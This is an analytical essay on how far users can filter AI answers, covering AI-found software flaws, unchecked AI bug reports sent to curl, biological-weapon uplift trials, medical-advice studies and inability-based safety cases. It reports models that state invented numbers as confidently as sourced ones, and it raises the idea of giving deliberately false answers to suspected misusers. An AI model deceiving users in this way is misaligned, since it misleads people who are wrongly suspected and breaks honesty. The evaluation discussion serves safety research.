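A professional translator needs 40 minutes to translate a page of a technical manual and five minutes to check a model's draft of it. On average she checks five drafts before finding one she can use, which takes 25 minutes and saves her 15. She could translate any page herself, but the whole 300-page manual would take her 200 hours alone and 125 with the model. If the manufacturer needs it within four 40-hour weeks, she can finish on time only with the model.

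An electrical engineer needs a steel bracket to hold a heavy transformer, which is normally a job for a mechanical engineer. Learning to design one properly would take him two weeks, but he can check a proposed design in two hours by repeating the load calculation and looking up the strength of the steel. He overlooks problems a mechanical engineer would notice, though, such as the effect of years of vibration.

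Suppose both engineers would accept 90% of correct designs, but the mechanical engineer would accept 2% of wrong ones and the electrical engineer 10%. About 92% of the designs the mechanical engineer accepts are then correct, compared with 69% for the electrical engineer. The electrical engineer finishes in about eight hours instead of two weeks, which saves him much more time than the translator saves, but he ends up with a bad bracket nearly a third of the time.

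An ecologist asks a model for a program that counts seals in aerial photographs. She can't program, but she has counted the seals in 100 photographs by hand, and she can test each program the model writes against those counts in ten minutes. On average she has a working program within an hour. Without the model she would have to hire a programmer. Her test covers only the conditions in her photographs, so the program might still fail in others, such as fog.

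The objection is wrong about the ecologist, because counting the seals in a picture is a different skill from programming. It is partly right about the electrical engineer, because he can't fully check a design he couldn't produce himself. The translator could have done the work herself, but the saving still matters.

### When the objection holds

The objection is correct when checking an answer means working it out again. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that chemistry experts who tested the model found it presented calculated quantities with the same confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them. The testers could tell which only by rederiving the numbers, and a tester who has done that no longer needs the model's number.

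It is also correct when the user works very quickly without AI. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial knew their own projects so well that using AI slowed them down.

The gain can also be small because the model helps with only part of the work. If a chemist spends 30% of a project reading and planning and the rest at the bench, a model that cut the reading and planning time to zero would shorten the project by at most 30%.

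### A hundred runs on a known flaw

Software security is a good place to test the objection, because an expert can often judge a report of a flaw much faster than they could find the flaw. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, described an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. (A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.)

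Heelan had already found one flaw by hand in a part of Linux that shares files over a network. To see how often o3 would find the same flaw, he gave it about 3,300 lines of the relevant code and ran the same request 100 times. The model had no tools and could not run the code.

| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Correct report of the known flaw | 8 |
| Report that the code had no flaw | 66 |
| False alarm | 28 |

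The published figures add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain the discrepancy. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model of the time, found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

On a test that allowed one attempt, o3 would score about 8% here. A majority vote over the runs would do even worse, because most runs reported no flaw. Of the 36 reports of a flaw, eight were correct. A user who could tell true reports from false ones would need to read only four or five, on average, to find a true one.

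Heelan then made the task harder by giving the model about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times. It found the known flaw in only one run. But while reading the other reports, he found a similar, real flaw that he hadn't known about. He puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

At that ratio, even if rejecting a false report takes only ten minutes, rejecting 50 takes more than eight hours. That may be worthwhile for a researcher who finds a previously unknown flaw in Linux. Heelan doesn't say how long he spent.

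Heelan is the kind of user the objection describes, since he had found the first flaw by hand, yet the model's reports improved his work on that flaw. When he read about the new flaw, he realised that the repair he had proposed for the first was incomplete. He went back to the earlier reports and found that some contained the same mistake, while others avoided it. He had used the relevant fact before, with another flaw, but hadn't thought of it this time. An expert can therefore fail to think of a better answer that he would recognise immediately if he saw it.

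Heelan says that he would have done a better job with o3 only "in theory", because there were so many false reports that he might not have read each one closely enough to notice the better repair.

### How far one case can be trusted

Heelan was one researcher working on one program. He chose which code to show the model and told it what type of flaw to look for, and the new flaw closely resembled the one he already knew. A less experienced person might not have known where to start. He also urged the model not to report false positives, but he hadn't tested whether this helped and compared it to saying a prayer.

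Nobody searched the same code without the model for comparison, so the experiment doesn't measure uplift. Heelan might have found the second flaw by hand. People are also more likely to write about successful searches than failed ones. The experiment shows that a model with a very low success rate can help an expert find something new, but not how often that happens.

Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scores 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. These scores aren't directly comparable with o3's 8%, which came from repeated attempts at a single flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access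 only to partner organisations that maintain important software.

A model with a high rediscovery score can still produce many false reports, because the score counts only flaws that are known to exist, and most of the code a user searches may have none. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a model finds nine of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other files. It produces nine true reports and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its reports are correct. The reports therefore still need checking, although a newer model may be able to do much of this by running tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a commercial product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for people to review.

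### When the sender doesn't filter

Curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, receives security reports that people have passed on from a model without checking them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports it had received that year appeared to be worthless AI output. Only about 5% of all the reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability.

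The project was receiving about two reports a week. Three or four people usually dealt with each report, and each person spent between half an hour and three hours on it. That is at least an hour and a half of work per report. One in every 20 reports described a real vulnerability, so the team spent at least 30 hours for each real vulnerability.

One in 20 of the reports the curl team received was true, compared with one in 50 of Heelan's, yet the team regarded this as a serious problem while Heelan was pleased with his results. He had chosen to run the search, could stop whenever he liked and knew in advance that most of the reports would be wrong. The curl maintainers hadn't asked for the false reports, and they couldn't safely ignore any report because it might have been real.

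The reward for finding vulnerabilities made this worse. Suppose someone who can't judge a report sends one with a 1% chance of earning $1,000. The expected reward is $10 for a few minutes' work, so the report is worth sending even though it is almost certainly wrong. A hundred such reports would take the maintainers at least 150 hours to check and contain one real vulnerability on average. The third premise holds for the sender only because someone else does the checking. curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

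In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl team a long list of possible flaws that he had found with AI tools. The maintainers were tired of false AI reports, but they welcomed this list because a large share of it was worth reading. It led to about 50 fixes, mostly for minor bugs rather than security vulnerabilities.

Counting the flaws people find using a model would therefore miss much of the burden. The sender may gain even when the sender and the maintainers together lose.

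### Biologists writing a laboratory protocol

Trials in biology give better evidence on uplift because some include a group without the model. AI developers run these trials to estimate how much a model might help someone make a biological weapon. Most assess written plans, so they don't measure whether participants could do the laboratory work.

In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task that other scientists had already published. Each participant had up to 16 hours, spread over three days. Graders scored the protocols out of 96 and checked 18 points for what Anthropic calls critical failures, which are errors that guarantee the whole procedure will fail.

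Six participants had only the internet. Ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 used Mythos Preview, in a version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview do the task five times by itself, with additional tools. Anthropic compared the results with those of an earlier trial in which ten people used Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 worked without a model.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
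|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete one. The best protocol had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

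Small differences between these groups mean little. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who had used the older Opus 4.5, but probably not because the newer model was worse at biology. The groups were small, and participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days.

The model also did about as well alone as it did with a biologist. Its five solo protocols each had three to five critical failures and scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists who used it. The extra tools may have helped, and five runs are very few. Still, there is no sign that the biologists' checking removed many of the critical errors, so a doctorate in biology apparently did not enable people to check this specialised task reliably.

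An average of 4.3 critical failures is also far from success. If each of the 18 points failed independently at the average rate of 24%, fewer than one protocol in a hundred would pass them all, and someone who couldn't recognise the critical errors couldn't tell which protocols had passed. Anthropic adds that there would still be a large gap between even a perfect written protocol and successful laboratory work.

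### What experts thought of the model

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts in subjects such as virology, immunology and biosecurity to work with Mythos Preview on dangerous scenarios and rate how much it helped. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

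In a separate exercise, ten biologists with doctorates but without this specialised background had up to 16 hours to write a plan with the model's help. Graders judged none of the plans to be both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed. The experts, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible plans.

That contrast is weaker evidence for uplift than it looks. Anthropic notes that experts can already devise credible plans of this kind, so their success doesn't show that the model made the plans possible. This is the situation the objection describes, and here the model mainly saved the experts time. They said it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into a single session.

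Several experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may simply find it harder to notice errors outside their own field. The electrical engineer likewise can't see what is wrong with the bracket, so after saving nearly two weeks he may feel that the model has been extremely helpful.

The experts' most common complaint was that the model recommended complicated approaches over simpler, more practical ones. It also stated speculative predictions as confidently as established facts, and it tended to elaborate on a flawed idea instead of pointing out its flaws. A user who started with a bad idea could therefore receive a long, detailed plan based on it. Asking again wouldn't help much if the idea stayed in the prompt.

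### Do experts gain more than students?

In a trial published in January 2024, OpenAI tested how much GPT-4 helps people with different levels of expertise in biology. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored their answers out of ten.

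| | Experts' average gain from GPT-4 | Students' average gain from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

The experts gained about three and a half times as much as the students in accuracy and twice as much in completeness. This is consistent with experts asking better questions and rejecting more bad answers. However, OpenAI didn't find the gains statistically significant, and the difference between the experts' and students' gains is even less certain. GPT-4 is also long obsolete. The trial is better read as an early hint that expertise and a model can complement each other than as a measurement of how much they do.

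A larger gain in points also doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain in what someone can do. One more point might get a student past an obstacle that had stopped them, while an expert who gained the same point might have succeeded without it.

### Specialists against generalists

More recent exercises have tested whether a model can help other trained scientists perform as well as specialists. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with six people experienced in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts in relevant subjects, and the other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease.

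Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge. The result is only weak evidence for that explanation. If all six teams had been equally good and ranked at random, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the specialists' lead would otherwise have been.

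The graders estimated that producing the strategies without AI would have taken between 40 and 95 working days, or 72.5 on average. The teams took 16 hours, or two working days. Even allowing for two people per team, this implies about 95% less labour. But the estimate is the graders' judgement from reading the strategies, and nobody tested them on crops. The saving would be worth much less if the strategies failed in the field.

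For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher on average than the three generalist teams. But the graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said they couldn't have completed the task without the model.

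The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing small technical problems and steering the model towards alternatives. For example, the model hadn't mentioned a trade-off between several resistance genes, and the specialists pointed it out. In its wider testing of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users carried those errors forward. The model readily revised its over-optimistic plans, but only after somebody questioned them.

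Checking includes asking follow-up questions as well as accepting or rejecting answers. The right question can get the model to correct a mistake, whereas asking for another plan may produce the same mistake again. Testers also reported that the model kept converging on the same design however they prompted it, which limits what a user can gain by asking for more plans.

Even experts disagree about how much Mythos 5.1 helps. Of the three chemistry experts who tested it, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. With so few people, the average would depend more on who took part than on the model. In the earlier chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model, but that non-experts also did significantly better with it than with only the internet.

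### The newest results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 in its biology tests. Several of the same weaknesses remained, and Anthropic thinks they limit how far the model can replace scarce human expertise.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its system card reports one exercise on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. According to the results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth exercise said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

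Those opinions are some evidence, since the participants had just done the work, but people can badly misjudge how much a model helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The participants in Anthropic's exercises also did the task only once, so they had nothing to compare their experience with.

The graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. The estimate for Mythos 5 was much higher, at 72.5 days, but this doesn't mean that the newer model helps less, because the tasks were different and so was the work that the graders had to imagine somebody doing by hand.

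In the same results, no report so far had received more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, including the one with the highest overall score, which a team of bacteriophage experts submitted. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered. Saving 15 days on a plan is less valuable if the plan probably won't work, and a user who can't tell that it won't may then spend months trying to carry it out.

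## Filtering answers without expertise in the subject

The users in most of these studies already knew something about the subject. A novice doesn't, which casts doubt on the second premise of the argument from filtering, that the user can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. But some ways of spotting a wrong answer need little knowledge of the subject. A novice can ask the question again, ask how sure the model is, look for contradictions, check the sources it cites, or try the answer out.

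Suppose a man who knows nothing about plants asks a model ten times why his lemon tree is losing its leaves. How much can he learn from each of these checks?

### Agreement and stated confidence

If the ten answers give six different causes, many of them are probably wrong, and he knows not to act on the first answer. He learns much less when the answers agree, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time and different models often share mistakes.

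Users can also combine repeated answers in ways other than a majority vote. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 descriptions of patients. Each model assessed each patient ten times, choosing between emergency care, other medical care and self-care. The best model was right 78% of the time. Taking the least urgent of several answers raised accuracy by four percentage points.

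That rule helps only if the models exaggerate urgency more often than they understate it. A novice can't tell whether they do from the answers alone. Somebody has to check the models' answers on cases where the right answer is known. The rule also treats all mistakes alike, although telling a person with a heart attack to rest at home is much worse than sending a person with a cold to hospital.

The owner of the tree could also ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Stated confidence is therefore most misleading on hard questions, where a novice most needs help. Models that reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates.

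People do worse still when they judge from the wording of an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read models' answers with their usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' own confidence matched that accuracy much more closely, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers to doubt.

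### Contradictions and cited sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help novices find mistakes, as they might by giving novices more to check. In the study, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of responses prepared in advance. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

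Explanations made people more likely to rely on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, so they could use contradictions as a warning without knowing the subject.

However, only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so somebody who rejected only those three would still accept three quarters of the wrong answers. If a model is right 5% of the time and its correct answers never contradict themselves, this check raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 5% to less than 7%. Twelve explanations are too few for a reliable estimate, but the check can't catch an explanation that reasons consistently from a false starting point.

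Sources worked better, making people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones. Links to sources give novices evidence from outside the model.

Following up a source still takes some skill. The source may not exist, or may not support the claim, as with 45% of the citations in the Colombian law study. Or it may be about a slightly different case. The owner of the lemon tree might find a page that recommends watering twice a week and not realise that it is about trees planted outdoors in Spain, while his is in a pot in Scotland. Many people don't look at the sources at all, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on the links.

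Doctors can get more out of the same check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When at least one source did, both the model's answer and the physician's final answer were more often correct. But the physicians could tell whether a medical article applied to the patient in question, and the paper still warns of false reliance.

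### Trial and error

To learn by trial and error, a novice only has to recognise success. The owner of the tree can water it less and see whether the leaves grow back, without understanding why they fell. The ecologist was also a novice at programming, but her own seal counts gave her a good test of the programs.

Trying things out works badly when the result is slow or ambiguous. The tree may recover because spring has arrived, and the man will credit whatever he tried last. A wrong treatment may kill the tree. The tree may also have several problems at once, so a correct remedy appears to fail because he hasn't found the others. A gardener can often use a failed treatment to work out what to try next, whereas a novice may learn only that it failed.

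*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a laboratory without human guidance on biological tasks that the researchers chose to represent skills with possible harmful uses. Half had leading models as well as the internet, and half had only the internet. Everyone could attempt each task as often as they liked.

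Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and the models often named the wrong ones. Participants with a model submitted their first requests sooner than the others but asked for the correct materials about as often, so they got answers faster without getting better at judging whether those answers were right. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. With so few successes, this difference could easily be due to chance.

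Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask the right follow-up question. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were less useful than they had hoped, while those without models became more convinced that one would have helped. A novice can reasonably lose faith in a model after bad advice and still not know which of its answers to reject.

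Participants in the trial also couldn't ask other people for help, since they could read discussion forums but not post on them. Outside a trial, a novice can often show a single answer to someone who knows the subject. That removes much of the difficulty of judging the answer, although people who intend harm may not want to draw attention to themselves.

### Members of the public with medical questions

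A novice can fail even when the model can give the right answer. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) describes a trial by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, for example whether to call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

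| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group. A test of the models alone would therefore have been very misleading about how much they helped these users.

Poor filtering was only part of the problem. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, so it had to answer a harder question than the one in the test. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap, the distance between a patient's vague or misleading description and a question a model can usefully answer. Asking again doesn't help if the patient leaves out the same symptom each time.

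But in other conversations, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the models often mentioned the correct condition, but it didn't make it into the person's final decision. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that responses often mixed good and bad recommendations, which participants struggled to tell apart. In the terms used for repeated sampling, these conversations covered the correct answer but the users failed to select it.

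The three models are old, and a newer one may be better at asking about symptoms the patient left out. That would help with incomplete descriptions, but a patient would still have to choose between good and bad advice whenever the model gave both. The trial is strong evidence that there can be a large gap between a model's score and its user's, but it doesn't show how large the gap is now.

### Novices with several models and plenty of time

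Participants in Oxford's study used a chatbot as they ordinarily would. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several leading models and hours to compare the models' answers. The study used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

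Ten participants from outside science and engineering, with backgrounds such as English literature and film, worked through many written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. A second group of 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one longer task each, either with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

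The paper says that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but this figure is an odds ratio. It compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. That is a large improvement for people with no training, though more than four in five answers were still wrong.

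The novices with models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the question sets.

Models did not help novices on one long virology task. Those with models averaged 0.534, and those without averaged 0.582. Everyone who attempted the task had received the most important published paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues think this turned the task into one of interpretation rather than research. If so, the paper gave the novices much of what they would otherwise have needed a model for.

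### Attempts to check, and what they achieved

Zhang and colleagues used AI to classify participants' notes. Of the novices with models, 83.1% tried to verify a model's output at least once, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. So most of them knew that the answers might be wrong.

The novices' checking often failed to help. On most of the task sets where scores could be compared, the best model working alone beat the novices who were using models. On questions about molecular biology techniques, the model scored 0.492 and the novices scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Some of this difference may come from novices using weaker models, since they can't know in advance which model will do best.

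The novices were also too sure of their answers. When they reported 100% confidence, those using models were right about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35%. Using a model therefore made confidence a slightly better guide to accuracy, but it also made high confidence much more common. Novices who acted only on answers they felt certain about would still have been wrong more often than right.

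Novices who deferred more to the models tended to get better scores. Nobody assigned participants to defer or to argue, so other differences between them or their questions may explain part of this correlation. Still, there is reason to expect it, because rejecting a model's answer helps only if the user has a better one.

Suppose that, on any question, a model is right half the time and a novice working without it is right 5% of the time. The table shows how often the novice ends up with a correct answer under four ways of using the model.

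| What the novice does | Final answer correct |
|---|---|
| Accepts the model's first answer | 50% |
| Rejects half the answers at random and substitutes their own | 27.5% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and substitutes their own | 47% |
| Makes the same checks, but asks the model again after each rejection | 82% |

The novice in the third row is good at spotting wrong answers but still does worse than someone who accepts every answer, because 11% of the answers this novice rejects are correct, compared with only 5% of the replacements. The same checks become very useful when the novice instead replaces a rejected answer with a new one from the model.

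The last figure assumes that the model has an even chance of being right on every attempt at every question. If it instead always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, the novice who keeps asking ends up with 50% correct, the same as from accepting the first answer.

Someone who defers to a model by accepting every first answer can do only as well as the model. If it is right 5% of the time, so are they. Deferring is a good policy for a novice whose model knows far more than they do, but it can't get reliable answers from a mostly wrong model, which is what filtering is supposed to do.

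### An exception with 18 questions

Novices working with models scored 0.278 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The models alone averaged 0.107, and the best of them scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions.

The exception is weak evidence that novices can filter difficult answers well. It is possible that they selected or improved answers well enough to beat the best model, which would be an important result, but the study used only 18 of these questions. A score of 0.278 is five correct answers out of 18, and the best model's score would be about four. A few participants also found questions from this test published in full online, and the team ended data collection for it early.

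### Trained biologists misled by one wrong premise

Training in a neighbouring subject doesn't always solve the problem. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of releasing a hypothetical kind of bacterium. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A long technical report on the subject, which was about to appear, provided a detailed standard for grading their answers.

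Ten participants who had an hour with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search averaged 28.5 out of 100, while two who had web search alone averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36 under the same grading. With only two people in the comparison group, these scores don't show that the model lowered anyone's performance, but they give no sign that it helped.

The model had confidently stated a wrong premise, and participants mostly accepted it and overlooked whatever didn't fit. Their knowledge of biology may even have made the mistake more convincing, because the model's claim agreed with what most biologists would have expected. All 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article at first doubted the conclusion they eventually reached.

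Esvelt, one of the report's authors, then questioned the same model for 15 minutes while trying not to give it any of the answers. The model's summary scored 80.2. The biologists had largely accepted the model's first claims, but Esvelt kept asking it to reconsider its claims, whether they were right or wrong. The model could therefore reach a much better answer than the one that misled the biologists.

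The experiment doesn't show that the biologists could have got the same result just by being more stubborn. Esvelt knew which lines of discussion were worth pursuing, and he acknowledges that he may have unintentionally given hints. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 with similar questioning and kept repeating its mistake. The experiment had 12 participants, covered one topic and used models that are now two years old, so it is best read as a case study of how much the result can depend on the person asking.

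### Do a model's mistakes protect against misuse?

If novices can't tell good advice from bad, a model's mistakes may keep some of them from causing harm. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible wrong answer could deter misuse better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who trusts a wrong answer may waste effort acting on it. They didn't experimentally compare refusals with deliberately false answers, so this remains a hypothesis.

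The Active Site trial and Esvelt's study give some support to the general idea. But the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study became much more accurate despite the models' mistakes, so the mistakes reduced the help they received but didn't eliminate it.

A model's mistakes might delay someone planning harm, but they also mislead people with harmless aims, and can keep a patient from going to hospital. Giving false answers only to users the developer suspects would avoid some of this harm, but it would put anyone wrongly suspected at risk.

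The larger weakness is that the protection can disappear quickly as models improve. Suppose a novice is restoring an old motorcycle and relies on a model for ten decisions. All ten have to be right, and he can't check any of them. If the model has an independent 60% chance of getting each decision right, he has a 0.6% chance of success. At 90% accuracy his chance rises to 35%, and at 99% it rises to 90%. An improvement that looks moderate on a test of single questions can therefore turn near-certain failure into a fair chance of success, even if the novice gets no better at checking answers.

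Recent evidence suggests that newer models no longer make some of the errors seen in the Active Site trial. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so participants were held back by more than a lack of hands-on skill. In the paper's example, a 2026 model gives the right advice where a mid-2025 model gave the wrong advice.

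This makes the trial's result less reassuring than it first appeared. When a company releases a new model, the quality of advice improves, but users' practical laboratory skill (often called tacit knowledge, because people learn it by doing) does not. The more the participants' failures came from bad advice, the less the trial shows about what novices could do with a current model. Novices might still fail with correct advice, and only another trial could establish how much it helps. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying too heavily on novices' lack of laboratory experience.

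Users can also improve. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors thinks that such trials may underestimate what people can do with a model outside a trial. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. Four new leading models appeared during the trial, and other companies can take months to build useful tools around a new model.

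More practice doesn't guarantee better results, though. On the one task where Hong and colleagues could examine this, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful. Someone can spend weeks asking questions without finding out which answers were wrong. Practice is more likely to help if it comes with feedback, or if the user learns to provide missing details and follow up on sources.

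Better models will still make mistakes, and a novice may find them harder to notice. Song and colleagues found that filtering helped less when the generator was more capable, because its errors were more convincing. A novice with a better model may therefore filter less well but need to filter less often. The remaining mistakes could still stop a project that requires every answer to be right, but that protection can't be relied on to last. If a widely used model gives everyone the same wrong answer, a successor that gets it right can remove the obstacle for all of them at once.

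## What a low score can and cannot show in an inability argument

A developer can measure a low score in a test where nobody filters the model's answers, then release the model to people who would filter them. How much this weakens an inability argument depends on what the developer uses the score to prove. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks step by step, so readers can see where filtering matters.

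### A template for cyber risk

The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. For familiar kinds of attack, the developer lists threat scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For unforeseen kinds, the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model quickly.

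In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the next skill level, cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find text hidden in a practice system. The developer measures how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model, sets score thresholds based on the results, and shows that the model scores below the apprentice threshold.

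Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, which are ways the argument could fail. For example, testers who want to release a model may choose tasks it does badly on. None of their defeaters concerns a user who filters the model's answers, but such a user affects four parts of the template.

### Where filtering enters the template

The first part is the choice of attacker. The template requires developers to test at least the "easiest" scenarios, on the reasoning that a model too weak to enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones. Filtering can reverse this order. If a model is right 5% of the time, a non-expert who cannot check its answers gets a correct one 5% of the time. A specialist who accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones has a 78% chance of ending up with a correct answer within 50 attempts. If the specialist could not have done the task alone, the model gives real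 help to the more skilled attacker and almost none to the less skilled one. The template can include skilled attackers, up to well-resourced states, but a developer who tested only the easiest scenario would miss the help the model gives them.

The score threshold raises a similar problem. Suppose apprentices solve 20% of the exercises and the model solves 10%, with one attempt at each. Within ten attempts, the model would solve about 65% of the exercises if it has a 10% chance on every one, or about 45% if it has a 20% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. It would stay below the 20% threshold only if it kept solving mostly the same exercises. A solver normally knows when they have found the flag, so a user who retries these exercises could get nearly all of those solutions. A real target may not give such a clear signal.

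Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds, and developers can calculate how cautious to be from the number of attempts a user might make. Coverage after k attempts can never exceed k times the average score, no matter how the model's chance of success varies between tasks. So to keep coverage below 20% for a user who makes ten attempts, a developer can set the single-attempt threshold at 2%. This calculation doesn't apply to users who check each step of a task separately, or whose later attempts build on earlier ones.

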